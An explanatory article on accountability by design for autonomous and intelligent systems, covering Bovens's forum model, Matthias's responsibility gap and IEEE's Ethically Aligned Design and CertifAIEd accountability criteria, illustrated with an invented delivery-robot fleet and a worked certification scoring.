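# Documenting capabilities and human control in intelligent systems as a requirement of accountability by design

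## What is accountability by design?

Accountability by design is the practice of building and running an autonomous or intelligent system so that identifiable people can explain its actions, answer questions about them and take responsibility for them. It applies to machines such as vehicles and weapons, and to decision software, general-purpose models and software agents. The engineering association IEEE calls all of these autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), meaning machines or programs that carry out tasks or make decisions with limited human direction. One of the main requirements is that people document what a system can do, where it fails and how people control it in each situation of use. They must write this record before the system is used and keep it current.

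An invented case shows who is involved. A manufacturer, the designer, builds small self-driving vehicles that make deliveries in a city. A grocery chain, the operator, runs twelve of them from one depot. One overseer in a control room watches all twelve on screens and can use a mobile data link to stop any vehicle or clear it to pass an obstacle. The vehicles carry groceries day and night, in dry weather and rain, past schools and across cycle lanes. Each combination of task, surroundings, users and people affected is a use scenario. One wet evening, a vehicle turns across a cycle lane and injures a cyclist. The cyclist, the police and the city all want an explanation, but it is not obvious who owes them one.

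### Accountability as a relation

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever may demand the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it an actor merely volunteers information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but can still secure redress.

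*Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi) applies this definition to AI, where people delegate tasks to a system and someone has to account for how the system performs them. It adds that the actor must recognise the forum's authority and that the forum's scrutiny must limit the actor's power. On this view, an organisation that answers only to itself is not accountable.

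Transparency, responsibility and liability overlap with accountability but differ from it, as the cycling accident shows. If the manufacturer had posted its test results on its website, it would have been transparent, but readers could not have demanded an answer. An engineer who knew that the sensors often missed cyclists in rain and still approved the vehicles for wet roads bears moral responsibility for the injury, even if nobody finds out. A court that orders the grocery chain to pay the cyclist's hospital bill establishes liability, and under strict liability the chain must pay even without proof of fault. The chain is accountable if, for example, the city's road authority can summon its director, ask why the vehicles were out that evening, reject the answer and suspend the permit.

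Not all writers on AI use the words this way. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports the computer scientist Virginia Dignum's definition of accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions to the partners, users and others with whom a system interacts. This definition requires an explanation but no judge or consequence, so a program that printed a reason for each of its outputs might satisfy it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning praiseworthy openness in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement under which a forum can call an actor to account. Policy documents on AI often praise the virtue, but a designer can build only the parts of the mechanism that depend on the system and its records.

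Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that transparency, reviewability and traceability have little practical effect unless someone must answer for failing to provide them. Transparency makes information available, while reviewability lets outsiders get the particular information they need to assess a system. Traceability concerns keeping records, which serve as evidence.

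### Answerability and auditability

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for public servants written for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gives a precise formulation of "accountability by design". The guide starts from two difficulties. The first is an "accountability gap", which arises because human officials can be called to account for their judgements, but a statistical model and its hardware bear no responsibility in the same moral sense. The second is that a typical public-sector project involves departmental leads, technical experts, staff who procure and prepare data, policy specialists and the front-line workers who use the result, so it may be hard to tell which of them should bear responsibility for a harmful decision.

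Leslie divides accountability into answerability, which concerns who is accountable, and auditability, which concerns how a forum holds them to account. Answerability requires a continuous chain of human responsibility from the first steps of design to the system's outcomes, with competent people who can justify both the decision and the process behind it in plain language. Auditability requires builders and users to keep records, including where the data came from and how they processed it, and to let reviewers probe the system while it operates.

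The definition begins, "All AI systems must be designed to facilitate end-to-end answerability and auditability." Its second and final sentence requires responsible "humans-in-the-loop" along the whole chain of design and implementation, and "activity monitoring protocols that enable end-to-end oversight and review". Engineers generally use "human in the loop" for a person who takes part in a machine's individual decisions. Leslie uses the term more broadly to include both the manager who commissions a system and the worker who watches it. The definition does not specify what the records should contain, and it does not mention capabilities, limits or use scenarios.

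A continuous chain is difficult to keep because it usually runs through several organisations. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), a survey on record-keeping for algorithmic systems, in-house staff helped design the system in 65% of responses, contractors or consultants in 41%, and firms hired to build a custom system in 32%, while 30% reported general-purpose commercial products. In-house staff helped run the system in 91% of responses, other businesses in 39% and consumers in 19%. In the delivery fleet, similarly, one firm would supply the cameras and another the maps, and an agency might employ the overseer.

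Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways a forum can deal with it. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He considers individual accountability morally far more adequate than blaming the head or the whole membership. It also needs the most detailed records, because the forum has to establish who decided what, and with what information. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that the parties differ in knowledge as well as power, since the provider of a model may know of a systematic limitation that its users cannot see. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that EU rules already trace an action from provider to deployer to overseer, but argues that they do not reach the many contributors whose decisions shaped the model's judgement.

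*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, proposes tying each obligation to specific evidence, such as a versioned test result, an approval record or a log (a time-stamped record that a system makes while it runs). For the fleet, the duty to test braking in rain would be tied to a dated test of a numbered software version, with the name of the person who accepted the result.

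### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that someone along the chain can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no such person for machines that learn, because programmers lose control over what they make.

He begins with the condition that a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act otherwise. With ordinary machines, the operating manual puts this condition into practice. By specifying what the device will do in normal use, it transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the device on. If the device then does something outside the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down his house with a properly working candle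 is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

A learning machine upsets this division because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. In a second example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The lift's software learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some errors. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control to assume responsibility,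 and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

The argument fits many current systems less well than it fits the rover. Leslie notes that most machine-learning systems run on a model fixed during training, so they do not change their own rules while in use. A weaker form of the difficulty remains, because Matthias also pointed out that people cannot read a neural network's knowledge from its weights and can only infer it from tests. The delivery vehicle's manufacturer may therefore be unable to predict a particular turn across a cycle lane, even though the software has not changed since the vehicle left the factory.

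The main reply is that people still decided whether to build the system, how much to test it and whether to release it. Even if they did not control the turn, they decided to put the vehicle on a wet road at night. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias allows for this reply in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He thinks this is a separate matter, and doubts that a safer alternative would always have existed.

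The reply moves the inquiry from the accident to an earlier decision, which a forum can judge only if it can find out what the decision-makers knew. Suppose the manufacturer's files show that the vehicles missed one cyclist in fifty in wet-night tests, and that a manager signed the release anyway. The manager then has to justify signing. The grocery chain has to justify sending the vehicles out in the rain if the manufacturer passed the figure on, but has a defence if the manufacturer withheld it. If the files contain no wet-night tests, the forum can ask why nobody ran them. If there are no files at all, everyone can say that nobody could have foreseen the accident, and the forum cannot check.

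Matthias objects to evidence of this kind. He writes that the fact that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that a failure rate does not predict the next failure. But a failure rate known before release shows how large a risk somebody accepted on behalf of others, and a forum can reasonably ask about that.

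Records will not close the gap in every case. Even after thorough testing, an accident may happen in a way that no reasonable test would have caught, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame. Somebody can still owe an account, however. Novelli and colleagues point out that a person can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability. The manufacturer would have to show its tests and explain why it thought them sufficient. Matthias's argument is therefore considerably weaker against a duty to explain than against blame.

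Some writers would fill the gap by holding the machine itself to account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that where an AI agent can cause significant harm, it will be useful to be able to hold accountable either the agent or an entity tied to it, such as its owner if one can be found. The proposal is strongest for software that keeps running after its owner has disappeared. Ordinary people sometimes blame machines too. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, 69 of 190 participants (36.3%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one scenario, and in the next phase blame shifted from the system to the victim or the user. But an AI system cannot currently lose a job or a licence, go to prison or compensate anyone, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes, so the consequences in Bovens's definition cannot apply to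 it. If a fleet's manufacturer and operator are known, blaming the vehicle would mainly benefit them.

### Why the record must exist before the harm

A forum that examines a release decision after an accident needs to know what the decision-makers knew when they decided. This is hard to reconstruct. The manufacturer may have updated the software since the accident, so a new test would measure a different system. Witnesses who know about the accident will struggle to judge how likely it seemed beforehand, and some will have reasons not to answer honestly. A dated record largely avoids these problems, provided that nobody can alter it undetected.

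An early record can also prevent the harm. Leslie distinguishes anticipatory accountability, which applies during design and development, from remedial accountability, which applies once a system is in use, and prioritizes the former. Bovens treats accountability as inherently retrospective, with actors explaining their conduct afterwards, but he too observes that actors who expect a forum's criticism often adjust their conduct in advance. A manager who must sign a record showing one missed cyclist in fifty may decide to keep the vehicles in the depot when it rains. This incentive works only if the manager believes that somebody will read the record and can act on it. Matthias seems to share this concern. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore every rule.

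The people who use the system also need the record. If, as Matthias holds, a manual transfers control by telling the operator what to expect, the operator needs it before an accident happens. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) accordingly places much of the work in the design stage, when developers document their choices, anticipate possible harms, set up logs of the interaction between people and the system, and state who makes which decisions.

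A record that was accurate at release can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. Leslie describes how a fixed model loses accuracy when the world no longer resembles its training data. If the city fills up with cargo bikes that the vehicles' training images did not include, last year's detection rate no longer describes the fleet, and an operator who relies on it is assuming a limit that nobody has measured.

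### Why capabilities and human control belong together

A capability is something a system can do, stated with the test conditions. A limit is a condition in which the system fails, performs worse or has not been tested. Human control is people's power to decide what the system may do and to change or stop what it does. Human oversight is the part of that control people exercise by watching the system and intervening. A record should cover human control as well as capabilities and limits, because all three affect whether the system hurts someone.

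The manufacturer's figure of one missed cyclist in fifty, for example, might come from tests in which a safety driver sat in the vehicle and took over whenever something looked wrong. It would then describe the vehicle and the driver together. The same figure might be tolerable if the overseer can always stop a vehicle in time, but alarming if she is also watching eleven other screens. Readers cannot interpret the figure unless the record also states who was watching, what that person could see and how quickly a command reached the brakes.

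Fairness to the overseer requires the same information. In an earlier version of Matthias's Mars example, a technician steers the rover by hand from Earth. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover is lost in a hole. Matthias says we would not hold the technician responsible, because she had too little control. A document that named the fleet's overseer as responsible but omitted the twelve screens and the delay on the data link would assign responsibility to someone in much the same position. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns of the same danger when a person signs off the results of an automated process in name only, so that somebody appears accountable although nobody has really checked anything.

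*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes responsibility gaps as a breakdown in the usual criteria for holding someone responsible, including knowledge and control. A record of capabilities and limits shows who had the knowledge, and a record of human control shows who could have acted on it. These records are, if anything, more necessary for software agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs, responsibility for these agents is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. At a minimum, it asks builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists or should exist in different scenarios, what that oversight can and cannot plausibly achieve, and which failures remain possible.

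### How the idea developed

The link between accountability and written records is much older than computing. Bovens, following a historian of the term, traces it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to give a count of what they possessed. The application of accountability to autonomous machines developed largely within the IEEE, which launched an initiative on the ethics of such systems in early 2016. A co-chair of one of the initiative's committees, writing in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), welcomed its international reach because most earlier efforts had been national.

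On 13 December 2016, the initiative published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment (IEEE, 2016). According to Robotics Law Journal (2017), the draft already found that a lack of documentation hinders ethical design and recommended that software engineers properly document all their systems. Version 2, dated December 2017 in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, adopted the term A/IS. It still framed accountability as the open question of how to ensure that designers, manufacturers, owners and operators are responsible and accountable (Explore AI Ethics, 2017).

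In 2019, the year of Leslie's guide, the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* turned the question into a requirement. People must create and operate A/IS so that the systems provide "an unambiguous rationale" for decisions made. The document also calls for registration and record-keeping that always let people find out who is legally responsible for a particular system, and it lists Matthias's article as further reading. IEEE's *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS)* (2023) restates the principle, now naming "industry, academia, and other bodies" as those who create and operate the systems and asking for a rationale for "all decisions they made". Here "they" could refer to either the organisations or the systems.

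## What does the engineering association IEEE ask for?

The IEEE makes its requests mainly in two documents. The 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends that designers and operators register certain facts about each system. A later specification from the IEEE CertifAIEd certification scheme lists the evidence that an organisation must show an assessor. Following either document is voluntary.

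### The registration list

In *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE asks operators and "creators", its word for designers and manufacturers, to register nine kinds of high-level information, so that people can trace the legally responsible party:

- what the system is meant to be used for
- the data and surroundings in which it was trained, if it was trained at all
- its sensors and other sources of data about the real world
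- its algorithms
- process graphs, which are diagrams of the steps in a procedure
- features of the model, from broad to detailed
- the interfaces through which people use it
- its outputs and its actuators (parts that act on the world, such as brakes)
- the goals it optimises, with its loss and reward functions

Loss and reward functions are formulas that score a model's errors or actions during training, so they record what the designers trained the software to optimize. In the delivery fleet, this entry might show that the training penalty for passing close to cyclists was small. Investigators could then look for the people who chose that penalty. The entry on intended use would help to divide responsibility between the companies. The manufacturer would have to defend the entry if it included wet roads, but if it listed dry roads only, the grocery chain would have to explain why it sent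 the vehicles out in the rain.

None of the nine items on the list is the name of a responsible person or company, so the register would serve its purpose only if it also recorded who filed each entry. The recommendation implies this but does not state it. The list also omits test results and known limits, and only the item on user interfaces comes close to covering human control.

Other parts of *Ethically Aligned Design* fill some of these gaps. One principle asks creators and operators for evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose. Another, on competence, starts from the worry that people who work with A/IS may become less likely, and less able, to question its decisions. IEEE therefore asks operators for written policies on how to run the system. These policies should cover:

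- the real-world uses of the system and any preconditions for using it effectively
- who is qualified to run it, and what training they need
- how to measure its performance, and what to expect from it
- the circumstances in which a person might need to override it

With the last item, the fleet's overseer would know when to stop a vehicle that seems to be driving normally. Under the principle, creators should also inform people affected by a system's output about the operator's role, the skills the work requires and the possible consequences of an operator's mistake. Both experts and the general public should be able to understand this information. The cyclist would benefit from it even though she never used the delivery service.

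### The CertifAIEd accountability specification

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) runs the CertifAIEd scheme, which has separate criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) contains the public criteria for accountability. Volunteers from law, computer science, safety, auditing and other fields developed the underlying scheme in 16 workshops.

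The specification defines ethical accountability in terms of taking responsibility for "actions, omissions, and outcomes" and their ethical consequences. Unlike Bovens's definition, it does not mention a forum. The people who assess an application perform some of a forum's functions, since they can question the evidence and withhold the certificate, but they cannot order an organisation to compensate anyone. The volunteers assigned responsibility only to people and organisations because they thought it premature to assign any to the systems.

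They also reasoned that staffing, management and technical problems can defeat good intentions, so they looked for factors that weaken accountability as well as those that support it. They identified five drivers and three inhibitors, each with its own criterion.

| Factor | What the organisation must show | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: governance, capability and maturity | A framework that ensures legal responsibility and ethical accountability | Organisation chart that includes the supply chain; assessment of potential harms |
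| Driver: clarity of operations | Analysis of every intended way of using the system | Specification of operational scenarios; manuals |
| Driver: human oversight | People's ability to understand the system and intervene | Intervention protocol; management sign-off |
| Driver: user interactions | Users' ability to know they are dealing with an A/IS, opt out and challenge its decisions | Notice before use; access to a human operator |
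| Driver: upholding the ethical profile | A match between the system's ethical profile and the organisation's policies | Register of ethical issues; audit reports; interviews |
| Inhibitor: random and systematic errors | A process for managing errors and limiting their effects | Test and incident records; emergency stop procedure |
| Inhibitor: rubber stamping | An ethics policy that works in practice | Board minutes; questionnaires from business partners |
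| Inhibitor: inadequate or nonexistent records | Records that identify who is responsible for proper operation | Logs; documents that assign responsibility for each stage |

IEEE assigns the criteria to five groups of duty holders. A developer designs a component or a whole system. An integrator combines components, tests the result and usually has to vouch for the whole system. An operator uses the system to deliver a service, a maintainer monitors, repairs and upgrades it, and a regulator enforces standards and laws. One organisation can belong to several groups. In the fleet, the camera supplier is a developer, the manufacturer is both developer and integrator, and the grocery chain is the operator. If the manufacturer sends out software updates, it is also a maintainer. These groups are more specific than the legal roles of provider and deployer, and a contract or statute may divide the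 duties differently.

The city's road authority would be the regulator. A regulator is unusual on such a list because it normally demands accounts from others, but the authority would have its own duties under seven of the eight criteria, all except clarity of operations. The specification also counts end users as stakeholders but gives them no duties. It does not list bystanders as a group, so the cyclist is covered only indirectly, through the requirement to assess potential harms.

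Low-impact systems must meet the fewest criteria, medium-impact systems more, and high-impact systems all of them. High-impact systems include any that are likely to injure people or harm their health, safety, privacy or welfare, so the delivery vehicles belong at this level. The public text marks all eight of its criteria as high impact, so readers cannot tell what a low-impact or medium-impact system must show.

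IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four stages of an application. First, an authorised assessor agrees the scope with the applicant. Together they then profile the product's ethical risks and benefits to decide which criteria apply. Next, the applicant collects evidence and writes a "Case for Ethics", which argues that the product meets each criterion, while the assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence. Finally, a separate certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and related material, writes a detailed report and issues the certificate and mark. Having a separate certifier is useful because the assessor has already helped the applicant improve its case.

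### Three criteria and their evidence

Clarity of operations comes closest to a record of capabilities and use scenarios. Developers, integrators, operators and maintainers must show that they have analysed all modes of intended operation, along with their surroundings, stakeholders and contexts, "under various scenarios". They must also specify these clearly for design, deployment and maintenance. The evidence consists of design specifications, a specification of operational scenarios, a functional design specification, and operating manuals and guidelines.

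For the fleet, the scenario specification would have to cover a night delivery in rain on a street with a cycle lane. It would also have to cover maintenance, such as a technician moving a vehicle around the depot with its sensors disconnected. The criterion requires the companies to describe these situations but not how well the vehicles perform in them, which is a matter for capability tests. Because the criterion concerns intended operation, a company could meet its wording without considering what happens when teenagers climb on a vehicle.

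Human oversight applies to all five groups. They must demonstrate that people can oversee the system throughout its life, including through any mechanism for intervening, and that they have reduced the harm that an intervention might itself cause. An overseer who stops a vehicle halfway across a cycle lane, for instance, may create the obstacle that a cyclist hits. IEEE asks for six kinds of evidence:

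- tools that explain the system's behaviour, in place from the design phase
- reasonable and proportionate human review
- a human intervention protocol
- a "black box" scenario protocol
- management sign-off of the intended use and its risks
- a chart of who is responsible and accountable throughout the system's life

The amount of review depends on the system. An AI chip in a thermostat needs review when engineers design and manufacture it, and product liability covers later faults. A healthcare robot, or software that makes decisions about insurance or hiring, needs human review throughout its life. The delivery vehicles are more like the robot, since they can hurt people long after they leave the factory.

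The specification doesn't describe what an intervention protocol should contain. A useful one for the fleet would list the warnings that require the overseer to stop a vehicle, and which vehicle she should deal with first when two need attention. It would also give the delay on the data link and name who watches the screens during her breaks. The "black box" protocol is even less clear. Engineers often call a system a black box when nobody can see how it reaches its outputs, so this protocol is most likely a plan for when nobody can explain what the system did. But *Ethically Aligned Design* uses "black box" for a device like an aircraft's flight recorder, which stores data for accident investigators. An applicant would have to ask the assessor which of these IEEE wants.

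Under the criterion on records, all five groups must keep adequate records of development, deployment and operation "in order to identify who is responsible" for the system's proper operation. IEEE lists seven kinds of evidence:

- an account of accountability practice that gives the reasons for choices and compromises, in line with the risk assessment
- continuing review and updating of the system's performance
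- a record of errors and malfunctions, with the remedy for each
- continuing review of legal and ethical requirements
- a process for putting right failures of responsibility and accountability
- documents that show who is responsible for each stage of creation, maintenance and operation
- logs of what people did with the system, who did it, how and when

The demand for reasons is especially valuable because a manager who released the vehicles despite poor results in wet-night tests would have to record why, and a forum could later compare that explanation with the results. The wording on logs is narrow. A log of what people did with a vehicle would show that the overseer cleared it to pass an obstacle, but not necessarily what the software detected before the vehicle turned.

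### A worked assessment of the fleet

IEEE has assessors give the evidence an overall score from 1 to 5, based on an aggregate of lower-level goals, and record whether there are any critical findings in the mandatory requirements. A score of 1 means the evidence does not meet the baseline requirements, 2 means it needs improvement, and 3 means it meets the requirements. A 4 "sustains" them and a 5 "excels" them. The usual pass mark is 3, but assessors may demand more where a failure would be especially dangerous.

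Suppose the manufacturer and the grocery chain apply for certification together. Their scenario specification is excellent. It describes 60 combinations of street, weather, light and traffic, and earns a 5 for clarity of operations. The overseer has a working stop button, but nobody has written down when she should use it. The scores for human oversight might look like this:

| Evidence for human oversight | What the companies submit | Score |
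|---|---|---|
| Explanation tools | A display of what each vehicle has detected | 4 |
| Proportionate human review | Monthly review of a sample of journeys | 4 |
| Intervention protocol | Nothing | 1 |
| "Black box" protocol | A short procedure for unexplained behaviour | 3 |
| Management sign-off | A signed statement of intended use and risks | 4 |
| Responsibility chart | A complete chart that covers both companies | 5 |

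The public specification has no formula for combining scores. If the assessor takes a simple average, human oversight gets 3.5 and passes. Raising the pass mark to 4 would not solve the problem, because the companies could bring the average to exactly 4 by improving the explanation tools, human review and sign-off from 4 to 5, and the overseer would still have no instructions.

The gap shrinks further when the assessor combines all eight criteria. If the companies score 4 each for governance, user interactions, errors and records, 3 each for the ethical profile and rubber stamping, 5 for clarity and 3.5 for oversight, the average is about 3.8. If a strict assessor gave human oversight a 1 because of the missing protocol, the average would still be 3.5. A buyer who saw only this average would not learn that the protocol is missing, which is the problem most likely to matter on a wet evening.

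The separate check for critical findings should catch the missing intervention protocol. The protocol is on the list of evidence for a mandatory criterion, and a high-impact system has to satisfy every criterion. An assessor who reasoned this way would record its absence as critical, whatever the average. But the specification does not define a critical finding or rule out certification when there is one. Its alternative to "no critical findings" is the mild phrase "areas requiring attention for improvement", which an assessor could also apply to the fleet.

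A minimum score for each item of evidence would remove the doubt, at least for items on which someone's safety depends. Without minimum scores, the detailed report matters more than the overall score, because the road authority can see from the report which evidence was missing.

### How much the specification can guarantee

The front pages of the specification carry a prominent notice that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". Interested parties comment on and approve a consensus standard under formal rules, whereas this specification is the work of an expert group. IEEE also disclaims any warranty of its accuracy or completeness and supplies it "WITH ALL FAULTS". Such legal notices are common and do not show that the criteria are bad, but they mean that an operator cannot present the certificate as proof that it met an agreed industry standard for accountability.

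The public text covers only the more general of two levels of accountability criteria. The detailed criteria may well define a critical finding or set out what an intervention protocol must contain. The applicant receives the criteria that apply to its product, but the cyclist and her lawyer can read only the general version, so they cannot fully check what the certificate means.

The public criteria also call for documents without stating how accurate the claims in them must be. The criterion on errors goes furthest towards measurement, requiring organisations to measure the relevance of their tests, the number and seriousness of incidents, and how quickly they can respond to an emergency. But it sets no maximum for any of these figures, and the organisation does the measuring. The manufacturer could submit a genuine record of its wet-night tests, with one missed cyclist in fifty, and leave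 out that a safety driver was ready to take over. The public text does not require the assessor to repeat the test or time the stop command.

It is reasonable for IEEE's criteria to be general, because the same text has to cover thermostats and healthcare robots, and no single error rate would suit both. IEEE lets assessors use different units and benchmarks for each requirement, and expects to adapt the criteria to particular sectors. A version for delivery vehicles could require tests without a safety driver and set a maximum stopping time. The general criteria are a sensible starting point, but their value for any product depends on details that outsiders cannot see.

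The volunteers anticipated that some applicants would do the minimum. They define rubber stamping as a cursory approach that follows the letter of an ethical requirement but not its spirit. To avoid it, an organisation must have an ethics policy that it can implement, measure and communicate to the public, and its board must regularly consider ethics. The evidence includes board minutes, annual reports, a named person in charge of the policy, a register of ethical issues and attention to values in recruitment. A company that was only rubber stamping could still produce most of this evidence. Questionnaires from business partners and other third parties are harder to fake because the company does not write the answers. The same is true of interviews with employees and clients, which appear under the ethical profile.

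Rubber stamping in this sense is a fault of organisations, whereas an overseer who approves whatever appears on her screen is mainly a problem of human oversight. The scheme's own marketing is also in tension with the criterion. IEEE SA tells applicants in *AI Ethics Certification* that the mark helps them "project an image of responsibility" and reduce liability. Companies may have good reasons to want both, but the same motives lead to rubber stamping.

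Certificates can also go out of date. IEEE acknowledges that certification gradually becomes less effective during its period of validity unless someone updates it to match changes in technology, culture, law, consumer expectations and practice. These changes mostly happen outside the product, but a software update can also change a vehicle's behaviour overnight. The records criterion helps because it calls for continuing review of the system's performance. The specification does not give the length of the validity period. In its promotional article *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage*, IEEE SA advises certified organisations to monitor their systems continuously and recertify regularly, but it does not say how often. By contrast, an assessor's authorisation lasts two years, according to IEEE SA's *Certificate of Recognition*.

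### Use of the scheme

The best-documented application, and one of the earliest, is in Vienna. In November 2021, IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark. According to IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, the system sorts incoming customer requests. It belongs to Wiener Stadtwerke, a regional infrastructure company that chose this email classifier from several AI pilot projects for a thorough ethical evaluation, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

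According to slides by Wiener Stadtwerke (2022), the Case for Ethics ran to some 150 pages. The evidence included the system architecture, technical documentation, role and process definitions, organisation charts, internal and public reports, strategy papers, screenshots, the results of data analysis, and slides and minutes from meetings. The assessment covered technical matters, such as the tuning of the model's settings, and organisational ones, such as human authority. This shows that an organisation can assemble the evidence for a modest piece of office software, but it is weaker evidence about the fleet. A misfiled email delays a reply and staff can usually correct the mistake, whereas a vehicle's error may be over before the overseer notices it.

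While the IEEE was still developing the scheme, *AI Certification* (2021) made recommendations for making it effective, including separate quality marks for transparency, accountability and bias, attention to the context in which people develop or use a system, in-house expertise in certification, and an enthusiastic audience. The IEEE had not yet decided whether to use auditors to verify applications. It has since created separate sets of criteria, a profiling stage that considers context, and a network of trained assessors and certifiers. But IEEE SA describes a single CertifAIEd mark, so a buyer has to check whether a product's certificate covers accountability.

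The network of assessors has grown quickly. Business Wire reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries in November 2024. By July 2026, IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* listed about 300, including many in the United States, Malaysia, Dubai, South Korea and Greece. The number of assessors is a poor guide to how many products have passed an assessment. The association also sells training to individuals. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification* offers short additional courses that apply the four sets of criteria to particular industries, technologies or regulations. Employing someone with this certificate does not certify a company's products.

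In 2026 the association also offered a lighter option for products. IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* describes it as a bridge between an unaudited product and a certified one. A licensed assessor does a basic review and submits it to a registry, and the product can then carry the words "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The company pays $499 a year for the listing and can later upgrade to full certification for a one-time fee of $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE SA states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification.

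The lower price may persuade small companies to examine their products for the first time. But customers may confuse the two labels. If the grocery chain advertised its vehicles as "assessed", few people would realise that this did not mean "certified". The road authority would need to ask which process the companies had completed, and to see the findings on human oversight.

IEEE SA's newer programme, *Responsible AI for Children* (2026), extends the criteria to more of a product's life. It covers digital products that children use or are likely to use, and draws on two IEEE standards, one on age-appropriate design and one on ethics and governance. Its assessment includes the context of use, a description of the system and its surroundings, testing, operation and monitoring, updates and change control, and retirement. The general accountability criteria lack an explicit check on updates,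 which would suit a delivery vehicle as well as a toy.

The scheme is a voluntary supplement to the law. IEEE SA writes in its promotional article that it intended CertifAIEd to match the principles of the EU's AI Act, but that the Act has its own assessment and marking requirements for high-risk systems. As of November 2026, IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* still presented the programme as a response to the lack of any "generally accepted test or standard approach" for the ethics of these systems.

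## How are capabilities and limits documented for each use scenario?

For each situation in which people will use a system, a scenario-based record gives evidence of how the system performs. Its writers first state the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and divide the use into scenarios. They then test the system in each scenario and report the error rates with their uncertainty. Finally, they note what nobody has tested and which events will make them revise the record. The IEEE criterion on clarity of operations covers the early part of this work, and IEEE's criteria for transparency add that organisations may examine hypothetical scenarios in advance. The method suits the delivery fleet, which does one job in one city, but suits general-purpose models and software agents much less well because people use them for so many things.

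### From intended use to scenarios

A statement of intended use has to be specific enough for a reader to tell when someone has gone beyond it. "Autonomous urban delivery" rules out almost nothing. If the statement instead reads "carrying up to 40 kg of groceries from one depot to addresses within five kilometres, on streets with a speed limit of 30 km/h or less", the city's road authority can see that a trip along a main road is outside the intended use.

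Misuse scenarios take more imagination to document. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose that analysts look at each point where information passes between a person and a machine. At each one, they ask whether the person will use it as the designer intended, or whether misuse, abuse or disuse is likely. In the fleet, the manufacturer could predict that an overseer might clear a vehicle to pass an obstacle without checking the camera picture (misuse) or ignore every warning after weeks of false alarms (disuse), and that teenagers might step into the road to make the vehicles stop (abuse).

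SAE International, which writes standards for the vehicle industry, defines a driving automation system's operational design domain (ODD) in standard J3016 as the conditions under which the system is specifically designed to function. These include restrictions on surroundings, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road or traffic features. The fleet's ODD might consist of mapped streets in one city, at temperatures above freezing, with working street lights after dark and a mobile signal along the whole route.

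An ODD describes the conditions engineers designed for, so a manufacturer can include rain in it without having tested the vehicle on wet streets. An ODD is also useless if nobody can tell when a vehicle has left it. A depot manager can check a limit of "no more than four millimetres of rain an hour at the depot's gauge" more easily than "no heavy rain", but it may rain harder three kilometres away. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a system could notify people when it nears the edge of its ODD, though the edge may be hard to detect. They also suggest that designers could add a safety margin around the expected conditions. They describe validating ODDs as very challenging and an open research question.

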